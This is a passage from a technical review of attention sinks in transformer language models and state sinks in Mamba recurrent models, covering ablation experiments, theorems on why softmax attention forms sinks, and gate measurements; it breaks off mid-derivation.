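# Attention sinks and state sinks in language models: are the units behind them replaceable or essential?

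## What sinks are, and what "replaceable" and "essential" can mean

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a large share of a language model's attention regardless of its meaning. Most transformer language models have one. Recurrent language models such as Mamba, which carry a fixed-size memory through the text, show related behaviour that researchers call a state sink. In both kinds of model, a sizeable part of the network responds most strongly to tokens that carry very little information. If that part could be removed, the model would be smaller and might be easier to interpret. Some researchers describe the units involved as replaceable and others as essential, but those words cover several different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

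### Attention heads and the first token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it outputs a probability for each possible next token. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, in front of the text. The model represents each token as a long vector of numbers. Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A unit that outputs zero therefore leaves the token's representation unchanged, which is called a no-op.

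Attention heads move information from one token to another, and each layer has many of them running in parallel. At position $t$ a head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It takes the dot product of the query with the key of every token up to $t$, and a function called softmax turns those scores into weights:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

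Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head's output $o_t$ is a weighted average of the values, and the layer multiplies it by one more matrix before adding it to the residual stream.

A head's attention weights are all positive and sum to one. Suppose a head copies information about the subject of a sentence to its verb, and the current token is a comma. There is nothing for the head to copy, but its weights must still sum to one. In most trained transformers, the unneeded weight goes to the first token. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in 2023.

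The surplus does little harm there because the first token's value vector is small. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key nevertheless points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which is enough to win the weight. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out what follows if the sink's value is roughly zero. Write $a_t$ for the weight on the sink and rescale the other weights so that they sum to one (the $\tilde{A}$ below):

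$$o_t \approx (1 - a_t)\sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{t,j}\, v_j$$

The sink reduces the head's output. With 95% of the attention weight on the sink, the output is a twentieth of what the same head would produce without one, and as that weight, $a_t$, approaches one, the head approaches a no-op. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models benefit from this because it limits how much the tokens' vectors blend into one another. Whether softmax forces a trained model to do this is a separate, mathematical question.

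The usual measure is the sink score, the average attention that a position receives. For the first token in a sequence of $T$ tokens it is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,1}$$

Gu and colleagues computed this score on sequences of 64 tokens and counted a head as having a sink if the score exceeded 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.07. By this count, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink on the first token, as do 97% in Mistral-7B, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in the older GPT2-XL. These sinks depend little on the meaning of the text, since the LLaMA3 figure is still 91% on random tokens. But if the input is a single repeated token, the figure falls to zero in the LLaMA and Mistral models, because every position then has the same internal vector and nothing distinguishes the first.

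These percentages depend on the chosen threshold, and Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require a mismatch between the attention a token gets and the information it carries, so high attention alone does not make a sink. By that standard, image models also have sinks, on patches of empty background.

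Some newer models still have attention sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads attend noticeably to the first token. The MiniMax team tried adding a learnable parameter to absorb the surplus attention, but the first token remained the main sink in several heads, and the team dropped the parameter. Other developers have adopted a gate that lets a head reduce its output directly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the attention layers of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, contain such a gate.

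### Recurrent layers and their gates

An attention layer keeps the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer keeps a single state of fixed size and updates it at each token:

new state = decay × old state + write

The layer's output at that token is a reading of the new state. In Mamba the network computes the ingredients afresh from each token. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write the update as

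$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $B_t$ sets how it enters the state and $C_t$ sets how the layer reads the state out. $A$ is negative, so the exponential lies between zero and one. The timestep $\Delta_t$ is the gate, and it appears in both terms. A large $\Delta_t$ drives the decay factor towards zero while it strengthens the write, so the current token overwrites the state. A small one lets the state persist and nearly ignores the token.

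*Mamba* (Albert Gu and Tri Dao, 2023), which introduced the architecture, includes a simple case where the state is one number and the update is $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, with $g_t$ between zero and one. If the old state is 2 and the input is 10, $g_t = 0.9$ gives a new state of 9.2, which keeps only a tenth of the old state. With $g_t = 0.1$, the new state is 2.8.

Mamba's gates don't have to sum to one across tokens, so a layer has no surplus weight to place, as an attention head does. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) nevertheless reports disproportionately large gates at boundary tokens such as BOS and newline, and calls this the state sink. Albert Gu and Tri Dao had already pointed out a use for large gates at boundaries, since a very large $\Delta$ would let a layer clear its state between documents. At the first token there is nothing to clear, so a large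 gate there amounts to a strong write.

Other groups have measured different things under similar names. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) rewrites the recurrent layers of Falcon-Mamba-7B as a matrix of token-to-token weights and finds that the first token dominates it (the first-token state sink). *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed direction in a head's state that holds most of the state's energy on any prompt (the rank-one state sink). The three measures may not pick out the same parts of a network.

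The units also differ in size. In the original Mamba (Mamba-1), each channel, or coordinate of the layer's inner vector, has its own gate. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one gate. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 model has 5,120 channels per layer, while the Mamba-2 model of about the same size has 80 heads per layer. Switching off one Mamba-2 head therefore removes a much larger part of the layer than switching off one Mamba-1 channel.

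Many recent models combine the two designs. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), which introduced Mamba-2, compares small 48-layer models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A pure Mamba-2 model reached 8.60, a transformer baseline 8.68, and a hybrid with six attention layers 8.26 (lower is better). Developers have since built full-scale hybrids, and Ma and colleagues at NVIDIA studied five of them. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, every fourth layer is attention and the rest are recurrent. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning has 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers. The same network can therefore contain both an attention sink and a state sink.

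### What an experiment can test

The basic tool is ablation, which means switching off a unit's output, or fixing it at a set value, and seeing what the model loses. In a transformer this takes one line of code. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) zeroes a head's slice of the output matrix, so the head still computes its attention weights but adds nothing to the residual stream.

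Researchers measure the damage either as lost accuracy on a benchmark or as a rise in prediction loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, measured in nats. One extra nat means the model gave the right token about 2.7 times less probability, for instance 11% instead of 30%, and three extra nats mean about 20 times less.

An increase in loss, measured in nats, is hard to interpret without a comparison, because deleting enough units of any kind damages a model. Jiang and Zhang therefore repeat their deletions on random sets with as many units as the tested set, a size-matched control. In one of their tests on a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, fixing the output gate of the state-sink heads at one raised the loss by 2.40 nats. Doing the same to random sets of the same size raised it by 1.80 nats on average, so only the remaining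 0.60 nats is due to the heads being state-sink heads.

With these tools the loose word "replaceable" comes apart into four claims, and "essential" can take a definite meaning as well.

| Term | Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Removable | A trained model loses little without the unit | Delete the unit and compare the model with its intact self |
| Substitutable | A constant or a stand-in can take the place of the unit's contribution, or of the sink token | Insert the unit's average output, or a different token, and measure the loss again |
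| Interchangeable | Either of two sets of units can do the other's job | Delete each set alone, then both together; or feed one set's output in where the other's belongs |
| Designed out | The sink does not form under a different architecture | Train a new model and compare its sink scores and quality with a baseline |
| Necessary | Deletion does clear damage that deleting comparable units does not | Delete the unit or set, repeat with size-matched controls, and compare |

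A head can be replaceable even when the model can't do without its output. If a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every input, it transmits no information, but the later layers have adjusted to that vector during training, and setting it to zero disrupts them. Replacing the vector with its average changes nothing, because the two are identical. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to such experiments, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, partly because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

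Interchangeability is the easiest of the five to get wrong. If two sets of units can replace each other in the running model, deleting either one should raise the loss only a little, and deleting both should raise it a lot. Equal increases from deleting each set alone don't show that the sets are interchangeable. If deleting set A raises the loss by two nats while set B is intact and running, B did not compensate for the loss of A, even if deleting B alone also raises the loss by two nats.

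Designing a model without sinks shows what a model could have learned under other conditions. It doesn't show that sinks can be safely removed from a model that was trained with them. Sink heads can also be neither "removable" nor "necessary", as when deleting them raises the loss by two nats but deleting random heads raises it just as much.

The sink token is also distinct from the heads that attend to it. Xiao and colleagues found that a transformer's predictions collapse when the first few tokens drop out of its memory. Sok and colleagues accept that BOS may matter to the model as a whole, but claim that many of the heads that attend to it don't matter.

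If deleting a unit does no damage, there are two possible explanations. The unit may have been idle, as an attention head is when nearly all its weight sits on the sink, or it may have been active and another unit took over when it was deleted. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied transformer, has a documented case of the second kind. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands a drink to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, do much of the work of producing that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting all three changes the model's margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads compensate for the loss, so the small change doesn't show that the name movers were idle. Deleting the backup heads along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much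 damage as the sum of the separate effects.

The backups are harder to spot than the name movers. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can give identical results on every per-unit measurement of the intact model, including single deletion. Their remedy is to delete the primary units first and then check which other deletions now do more damage. Even then, not every apparent rescue comes from a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces part of the effect to heads that already counteract the deleted ones in the intact model.

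The label "idle" also applies only to the texts tested. Sok and colleagues measured their sink scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a head that is idle on those questions may well be active on computer code.

### The dispute

Jiang and Zhang write that "SDPA sink heads are replaceable", where SDPA stands for scaled dot-product attention, the softmax attention described above. They say the state-sink heads in Mamba-2 are not replaceable, because the model relies on them both for predictions just after BOS and for retrieving facts from earlier in a text.

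The two halves of this contrast rest on different experiments. For the attention heads, Jiang and Zhang cite *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, in which Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained new transformers with a small gate on each head's output. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the gated models predicted text slightly better than the baseline. In the table's terms, they designed the sink out. They did not remove a sink head from a finished model and let another take its place. For the Mamba heads, Jiang and Zhang ran deletions on finished models with size-matched controls, which is the test for "necessary". Both results could hold even if transformers and Mamba did not differ in this respect. A like-for-like comparison would require deleting sink heads from trained transformers, or training a Mamba variant in which the state sink does not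 form.

Jiang and Zhang ran the first of these as a side experiment on four transformers from the Pythia family, and the result fits poorly with their own summary. Zeroing the sink heads did more damage than zeroing random heads in all four models. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the difference was 2.22 nats, about the same as the 2.13 nats they measured for the state-sink channels of the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1. Sok and colleagues deleted heads one at a time from Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models and found that removing those with high sink scores made almost no difference to accuracy.

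Studies of recurrent models also differ in what they examine. Jiang and Zhang studied the gate-based state sink in pure Mamba models, while Ma and colleagues studied the rank-one state sink in hybrids. When Ma and colleagues replaced that sink with its average over other prompts, the loss rose by 0.002 nats per token. By that measure, the state sink is almost entirely replaceable.

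## Theory: why softmax attention forms sinks

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. As Su and colleagues point out, a weight vanishes only if another token's score is infinitely higher. A head with nothing to copy still outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and that average must be close to zero to leave the current token's representation alone. Making every value vector small would achieve this, but the head would then be useless when it did have something to copy. The value vectors could also cancel one another out, but that would depend on the words in the text. It is more reliable to put nearly all the weight on one token that is always present and has a value vector close to zero.

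### A worked example

Researchers call the scores that enter softmax logits. Suppose 1,000 ordinary tokens all have logit 0 and the sink has logit $s$. Each ordinary token adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, so the sink's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + 1000}$$

For a share of 99%, $e^s$ must be 99,000, which means a logit of about 11.5. If the sink's value has norm (length) 0.01 and no other value has a norm above 1, the output satisfies

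$$\|o\| \le 0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.02$$

Without the sink, the head would output the plain average of the 1,000 values, which could have a norm as large as 1. The sink's logit only has to be slightly larger for longer texts. With 100,000 ordinary tokens at logit 0, a sink logit of 16.1 is enough.

The reasoning also runs the other way. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on a sink and its output has norm at most $\delta$, then the sink's value can't be large:

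$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest norm of any value. With the numbers above, the limit is about 0.03. (A sink with a value of ordinary size has a different effect, which they call broadcast: it adds a shared vector to every token that attends to it.) They also trained a single head on random vectors, with a target of zero for vectors on one side of a fixed plane and a copy of the input for the rest. A head that is always off fails at this task. Cancellation was open to the head as a solution, but in the runs they tested, training settled on a sink with a value near zero.

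A sink whose value is exactly zero is equivalent to a gate on the head's output, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves.

### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink to solve one kind of task, so the sink is not always just a convenient solution.

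The task uses artificial sequences of at least four tokens. The first is BOS, and one of the others, at a random position $j$, is a trigger. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The remaining coordinates hold its content, which is random and continuous (zero for BOS). The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out BOS:

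$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}, \qquad y^{(i)} = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

Some heads in real models behave much like this. Barbero and colleagues describe one in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, BOS has the smallest value norm of any token and the apostrophe has the largest. In 2024, Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles.

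The first theorem covers a model with one layer and one softmax head. Ran-Milo measures the model's error as the largest error at any position of any possible sequence. If that error is small enough, the head puts nearly all its attention on BOS at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to one as desired.

The proof is by contradiction. The first position can attend only to itself and must output zero, so if the model's error is at most $\eta$, the value of BOS has norm at most $\eta$. Now suppose that at some ordinary position the head puts a fixed share $\gamma$ of its attention on an ordinary token $z$. Other tokens might cancel the contribution of $z$ in a long sequence, but $z$ can also occur directly after BOS, whose value is too small to cancel much, and the output there must also be close to zero. Adding tokens to a sequence can only lower the softmax weight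 of those already in it, so the weight on $z$ is at least as large in the short sequence as in the long one. This covers the case where $z$ attends to itself, and a similar argument with three-token sequences covers the case where another token attends to $z$. In both cases the value of $z$ has norm at most $4\eta/\gamma$, which is close to zero when $\eta$ is small relative to $\gamma$.

The supposed failure has some fixed probability of happening, so this must be true of more than a few exceptional tokens. Two of the erased tokens must therefore differ by a definite amount in a single content coordinate. When each in turn is at position 2, with the trigger at position 3, the correct outputs differ by half the difference between the two tokens. The model can't reproduce that difference, because both tokens have values near zero and the only sizeable term in its output is a multiple of the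 trigger's value, so the error can't be small.

The proof depends on a token's value being the same for every position that attends to it. That value can't be close to zero for the positions that should output nothing and also informative for the trigger. BOS is the one token that the trigger never has to copy, so its value can be zero. The proof works for any attention weights that sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises the weight of another, so it doesn't require the exponential in softmax.

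One step of the argument moves tokens from anywhere in the sequence to positions 2 and 3. But in a language model a token's vector usually carries information about its position, so the vector of the fortieth token may never occur in second place. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, call it a strong assumption that tokens can be moved this way, and give a proof that avoids it. They assume that BOS has value zero and that the head's output uses every dimension of its input at some point, so the value matrix can't erase any token. If all the other tokens' vectors also lie on one side of a plane through the origin, no weighted average of them can be zero, so a head that must output zero can attend only to BOS. This geometric condition seems realistic, because in the middle layers of GPT-2 small,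 Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B the other tokens' vectors all point away from that of BOS. For Ran-Milo's task, their method also shows that the share of attention that doesn't go to BOS is at most a constant times the model's error.

The result for deeper models is weaker. If a stack of several attention layers solves the task with a small enough error, then on nearly every input with the trigger at position 3 or later, at least one layer puts nearly all its attention on BOS from at least one ordinary position. Ran-Milo proves this by multiplying the layers out into what is in effect one large layer. This works because the stack has no residual connections or feed-forward layers, but language models have both. The theorem also doesn't determine which layer has the sink. A layer could satisfy it by attending to BOS from a single position, which would not make any of its heads a sink head by the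 usual measure.

### Trained models and the ReLU control

Ran-Milo also trained small models on the task, using 16-token sequences, until the largest error in a batch of 128 was below 0.01. As the theorem predicts, the one-layer softmax model put almost all its attention on BOS at every position except the trigger. This pattern hardly varied across 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8.

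The deeper models had several heads per layer and residual connections, so their results show whether the pattern extends beyond the theorem's setting. In a model with two layers of two heads, all four heads formed strong sinks. In a model with four layers of four heads, every layer had at least one sink head, but some heads did not form sinks. The third head of the last layer put almost no attention on BOS at any position, and the model still solved the task.

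For the control, Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens after BOS. These weights need not sum to one and can all be zero. This allows a simple exact solution that never attends to BOS. When the current token is the trigger, every token except BOS gets a score of one, and all other scores are zero. The head then computes the average at the trigger and outputs zero elsewhere. Trained ReLU models with one, two or four layers also formed no sinks, and the one-layer model was about as accurate as its softmax counterpart. The task and the training were the same, so the sinks in the softmax models must come from the attention function.

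This is good evidence about the mechanism, but it comes from a task built to require it. Súkeník and colleagues looked in language models for heads that split most of their attention between BOS and the immediately preceding token, with a substantial share on each. A head would show this pattern if it copied from the preceding token at some positions and was inactive at others. The pattern appeared in 16% of heads in GPT-2, 13% in Llama 3.1-8B and 21% in Gemma 7B. The theorem may therefore be relevant to a sizeable minority of heads, though attention patterns alone don't show that those heads are performing such a task.

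### What the theorem makes necessary

Ran-Milo's title uses "necessary" to describe a mechanism. A softmax head that must copy at some tokens and output nothing at others has to put its unused weight on a token like BOS. The paper's theorem has no bearing on whether a particular unit is necessary in the sense that deletion experiments test. Swapping two heads in the same layer, together with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so no particular slot in the network has to hold the sink.

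A sink may also be provably necessary for what a head does, even if the head can be removed with little effect on the model. Without the apostrophe head, Gemma would lose whatever that head contributes after apostrophes, but on a text with no apostrophes, the loss would probably be close to nothing.

The theory suggests that a sink head has some use. Súkeník and colleagues consider a model that has reached the best trade-off between prediction error and a penalty on large weights. If a head in such a model attends mainly to BOS at some tokens, it must produce a nonzero output at others, because otherwise the penalty would have shrunk its weights to zero. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, so a real sink head could still be idle at every token.

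Ran-Milo also predicts from the theorem that penalising attention to BOS, while keeping softmax, will either impair the no-op or make the model form an equivalent sink at another token or in another head. A change that lets a head output zero directly should avoid both problems.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

The no-op account explains sinks one head at a time, while Barbero and colleagues consider the network as a whole. Every attention layer averages vectors from different tokens, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. In a simplified transformer with no residual connections or nonlinear parts, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth, which is called rank collapse. Real transformers are less prone to this, but Barbero and colleagues argue that they can still mix tokens too much, especially in deep models and long texts, and that sinks slow the mixing.

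Their mathematical argument concerns how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers. Write $r_j^{(L)}$ for the vector of token $j$ at that point. Then

$$\left\|\frac{\partial r_j^{(L)}}{\partial r_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}\,\bar{\alpha}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}$$

The constant $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. A path goes from token $i$ to token $j$, and at each layer it either moves to a later token or stays where it is. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the attention weight for one step of the path, summed over the layer's heads, with an extra term for the residual connection if the path stays where it is.

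BOS comes first and attends only to itself, so a change to a later token cannot affect it. The more attention heads give to BOS, the less weight remains on the paths that carry such a change to other tokens. If every head moved 90% of the attention it gives each other token to BOS, each hop between two of those tokens would keep a tenth of its weight, and a path with two such hops would keep a hundredth.

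The argument has gaps. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed to keep the derivatives manageable, so it leaves out how changing a word affects where other tokens attend. It also leaves out layer normalisation. The formula is only an upper bound, so a smaller right-hand side doesn't guarantee that the actual sensitivity is smaller.

The over-mixing account assumes that denser attention makes tokens more alike, and this seems to hold in trained models. Súkeník and colleagues show that the value and output matrices could in principle undo the averaging. They then check four models, LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. Roughly half the heads meet a condition under which more uniform attention makes tokens more similar, and few meet the condition for the opposite effect. Replacing the attention weights with a uniform average also raised the similarity between tokens considerably.

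Barbero and colleagues offer three main pieces of evidence for the account. In the first, they gave Gemma 7B a passage about Shakespeare and changed one word, "greatest", to "best". With BOS in front, the change had a limited effect on the vectors of other tokens. Without BOS, it spread much further, and the attention patterns became smoother. But removing BOS can break a model, which may partly explain the wider spread in Gemma. In small models that the same team trained with BOS always first, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 nats.

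The second test compares Llama 3.1 models of different sizes. Here a head counts as having a sink only if the first token receives more than 80% of the head's attention on average.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78% |

The trend matches the account's prediction, but the larger models are wider as well as deeper and have many more heads per layer. A model with more heads might have more of them with little to do. The comparison can't separate the effects of depth, width and number of heads.

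Context length is a cleaner test because Barbero and colleagues set it themselves. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, with contexts of between 128 and 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent in the models trained with 128-token contexts and much more common in those trained with longer ones. All the models reached similar validation losses.

### Where the two accounts differ

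The accounts overlap a good deal, because a head that outputs nothing also mixes nothing, and Barbero and colleagues describe the sink as a way to build an approximate no-op. Both accounts explain why the sink is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to. Under both, zeroing the output of a resting head should do little harm, but removing the sink token should do a lot, because the heads would then spread their attention over the text.

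The over-mixing and no-op accounts differ over what could replace a sink. A head could prevent mixing by having each token attend only to itself. Its output would not be zero, but no information would move between tokens. Súkeník and colleagues find that 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on the current token. The over-mixing account doesn't obviously explain why a head would form a sink instead of this pattern. The no-op account does, since a head that attends to the current token generally still writes something to the residual stream.

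Súkeník and colleagues suggest that the penalty training usually puts on large weights also favours sinks. A sink needs smaller weights because every token has to match only one key, whereas a head that makes each token attend to itself has to tell all the tokens apart. In their simplest case, with $T$ tokens after BOS whose vectors are all at right angles, the penalty on the query and key matrices is proportional to $\sqrt{T+1}$ for a sink and to $T+1$ when each token attends to itself. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 32 against 1,001. The overall penalty can still be lower when tokens attend to themselves if later layers can use the head's output.

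The two accounts also differ in their predictions about length and depth. On the no-op account, a sink is useful whenever a head must act at some tokens and do nothing at others, however short the text. Ran-Milo's one-layer models formed nearly perfect sinks on 16-token sequences. Over-mixing can't explain those sinks, because one layer gives vectors no deep stack in which to blend. However, the no-op account doesn't readily explain why language models trained on 128-token sequences have almost no sinks. Such models may develop fewer heads that act only occasionally, or a little unwanted averaging may be harmless when there are few tokens to average, but neither explanation follows from the theorem.

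Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, complicate the over-mixing account. They too find that the context lengths used in training are a main driver of sinks, along with the dimension of the attention heads. But they interpret sinks as a way to bias some heads towards nearby words, and report that suppressing sinks doesn't make a model worse at predicting text. If so, a model can keep its tokens distinct by other means, and sinks are at most one defence against over-mixing. Most plausibly, the no-op explains what a sink does in a head, and limits on mixing help to explain why large models with long contexts have so many sinks.

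### Recurrent layers have no weight to spare

None of this carries over directly to Mamba. The simple one-number version of its update, $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, shows why. After $t$ tokens, the starting state still has the weight

$$\prod_{s=1}^{t} (1-g_s)$$

and that starting state is zero. If the gate is 0.001 at each of 1,000 tokens, 37% of the weight remains on the empty state. The layer thus has a built-in place for unused weight, and it doesn't have to turn a token into one. The full model can also produce a small output at any token by making the vector $C_t$, which reads out the state, small.

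Ran-Milo therefore limits the claim to softmax and says that sinks do not appear in Mamba-based models. The sum-to-one argument doesn't explain why a network would learn the large gates that Jiang and Zhang measured at boundary tokens. Over-mixing doesn't obviously explain them either, because although a recurrent state blends tokens, the layer can keep a token out by making its gate small.

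## Measurements: what has been called a sink in recurrent models

Of the three groups that reported a state sink in 2026, one measured a gate, one a set of token-to-token weights, and one a direction in the state. Deleting or replacing "the state sink" therefore means something different in each case.

### Gates that open at boundary tokens

Mamba computes each gate in two steps. The network produces a raw number $u$ for the unit and the token, and then applies a function called softplus:

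$$\Delta = \ln(1 + e^{u})$$

The gate is close to zero when $u$ is very negative and close to $u$ when $u$ is large. Jiang and Zhang, whose paper appeared in June 2026, recorded $u$ for every unit on 30 Wikipedia documents. They averaged it over each of four classes of token (BOS, newline, punctuation and whitespace words) and subtracted the unit's average over a reference set of tokens outside the class:

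$$D_c = \bar{u}_c - \bar{u}_{\text{ref}}$$

A unit is a BOS-specialist if $D_{\text{BOS}}$ exceeds 0.5 and the other three differences do not. It is a dual unit if exactly two of the four differences exceed 0.5. A unit's gate has the same value at BOS in every text because nothing precedes BOS, but at a newline it can vary with the preceding text.

Jiang and Zhang chose a threshold of 0.5 because softplus turns 0.5 into a gate of about 0.97, which they treat as open. But their rule applies the threshold to the difference between a unit's average raw number at BOS and its average elsewhere. A unit that averages −5 elsewhere and −4.5 at BOS passes, although those values correspond to gates of only 0.007 and 0.011. A BOS-specialist is thus a unit whose gate opens more at BOS than elsewhere, though it may still be small at BOS.

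| Model | Units per layer | BOS-specialists | Dual units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 1,536 channels | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Mamba-1 370M | 2,048 channels | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Mamba-1 1.4B | 4,096 channels | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 5,120 channels | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Mamba-2 130M | 24 heads | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 64 heads | 8.2% | 26.9% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 80 heads | 5.0% | 35.4% |

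These figures are averages over layers, and the layers differ widely. In the smallest Mamba-1, 76% of the channels in the first layer are BOS-specialists, compared with 0.5% in the median layer. In the largest, the first layer has only 10%, and the highest share, 93%, is in another layer.

Mamba-2 has far fewer specialists than Mamba-1, and coarser units alone don't explain the gap. When Jiang and Zhang averaged random groups of up to 64 channels in the largest Mamba-1, the share of BOS-specialists stayed at 29–30%. Groups of 64 left 80 groups per layer, as many as Mamba-2 has heads. A likelier cause is that all the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one gate, which has to handle several kinds of token, though the two models also differ in state size and other respects.

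A unit counts as a BOS specialist only if it responds to BOS and to no other class, so a head that responds very strongly to both BOS and newline is excluded. A stricter threshold produces more specialists, because some heads that passed for two classes now pass only for BOS. In the largest Mamba-2, 154 of the 5,120 heads are BOS specialists at a threshold of 0.3, 254 at 0.5 and 514 at 1.0. The 5% in the table corresponds to the 0.5 threshold, and the other two would give 3% and 10%.

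The idea that gates switch between a low and a high state has better support. Jiang and Zhang applied four statistical tests for two peaks in the distribution of $u$, separately for each layer and token class. In the four models they studied, at least three tests found two peaks in 87–100% of cases. When they required all four tests to agree, the figure for the largest Mamba-2 model dropped to 42%.

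### Other measures pick other units

Jiang and Zhang also scored every unit on four other measures related to sinks. The first detects unusually large inputs to the recurrence. It comes from Quamba, a method for quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Quantisation works badly when a few numbers are much larger than the rest, and in transformers such outliers often accompany attention sinks. The second measure estimates how much of the state survives over many tokens, and comes from LongMamba, a method for extending Mamba's usable context. The third is how often $u$ exceeds 0.7, and the fourth is the unit's learned decay parameter.

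Before running the comparison, they predicted that for at least three of the four, the top 10% of units would have an overlap above 0.4 with the set of BOS-specialists. Overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of 100 units with an overlap of 0.4 share 57 units. The observed overlaps were between 0.07 and 0.15, or 13 to 26 shared units for sets of that size. Chance alone would give about 0.05.

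Set size may account for part of the shortfall. Specialists make up 29% of the channels in the largest Mamba-1, so if the comparison used all of them, a tenth of the channels could overlap with them by at most 0.34. Set size doesn't explain the shortfall in Mamba-2, where the best overlap was about 0.15 even though overlaps of almost 0.5 or more were possible.

The measure with the worst match is how often $u$ exceeds 0.7. On Mamba-2, its overlap with the BOS-specialists is only 0.03–0.07, below the headline range and no better than chance. This is the most surprising result, because the measure and the probe use the same gate. The overlap is probably low because the measure is highest for units whose gates are open on many tokens, while the probe subtracts a unit's ordinary level and measures the rise at BOS.

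The relations among the other measures also change with the architecture. A large gate clears the state, so how often a unit's gate is large should correlate negatively with how well its state survives. The two larger Mamba-2 models show this correlation (about −0.44), but the Mamba-1 models do not (between −0.02 and +0.20). Quamba's outliers correlate negatively with the decay parameter in all four Mamba-1 models but not in Mamba-2. Jiang and Zhang conclude that the measures are not interchangeable, and that the units counted as the state sink depend on the method even before any units are deleted.

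### Rewriting the recurrence as token-to-token weights

The second measure starts from a piece of algebra that makes a recurrent layer look like an attention layer. Take one channel of Mamba and write its negative decay parameter as $A = -a$. The state is zero before the first token, so after two tokens it is

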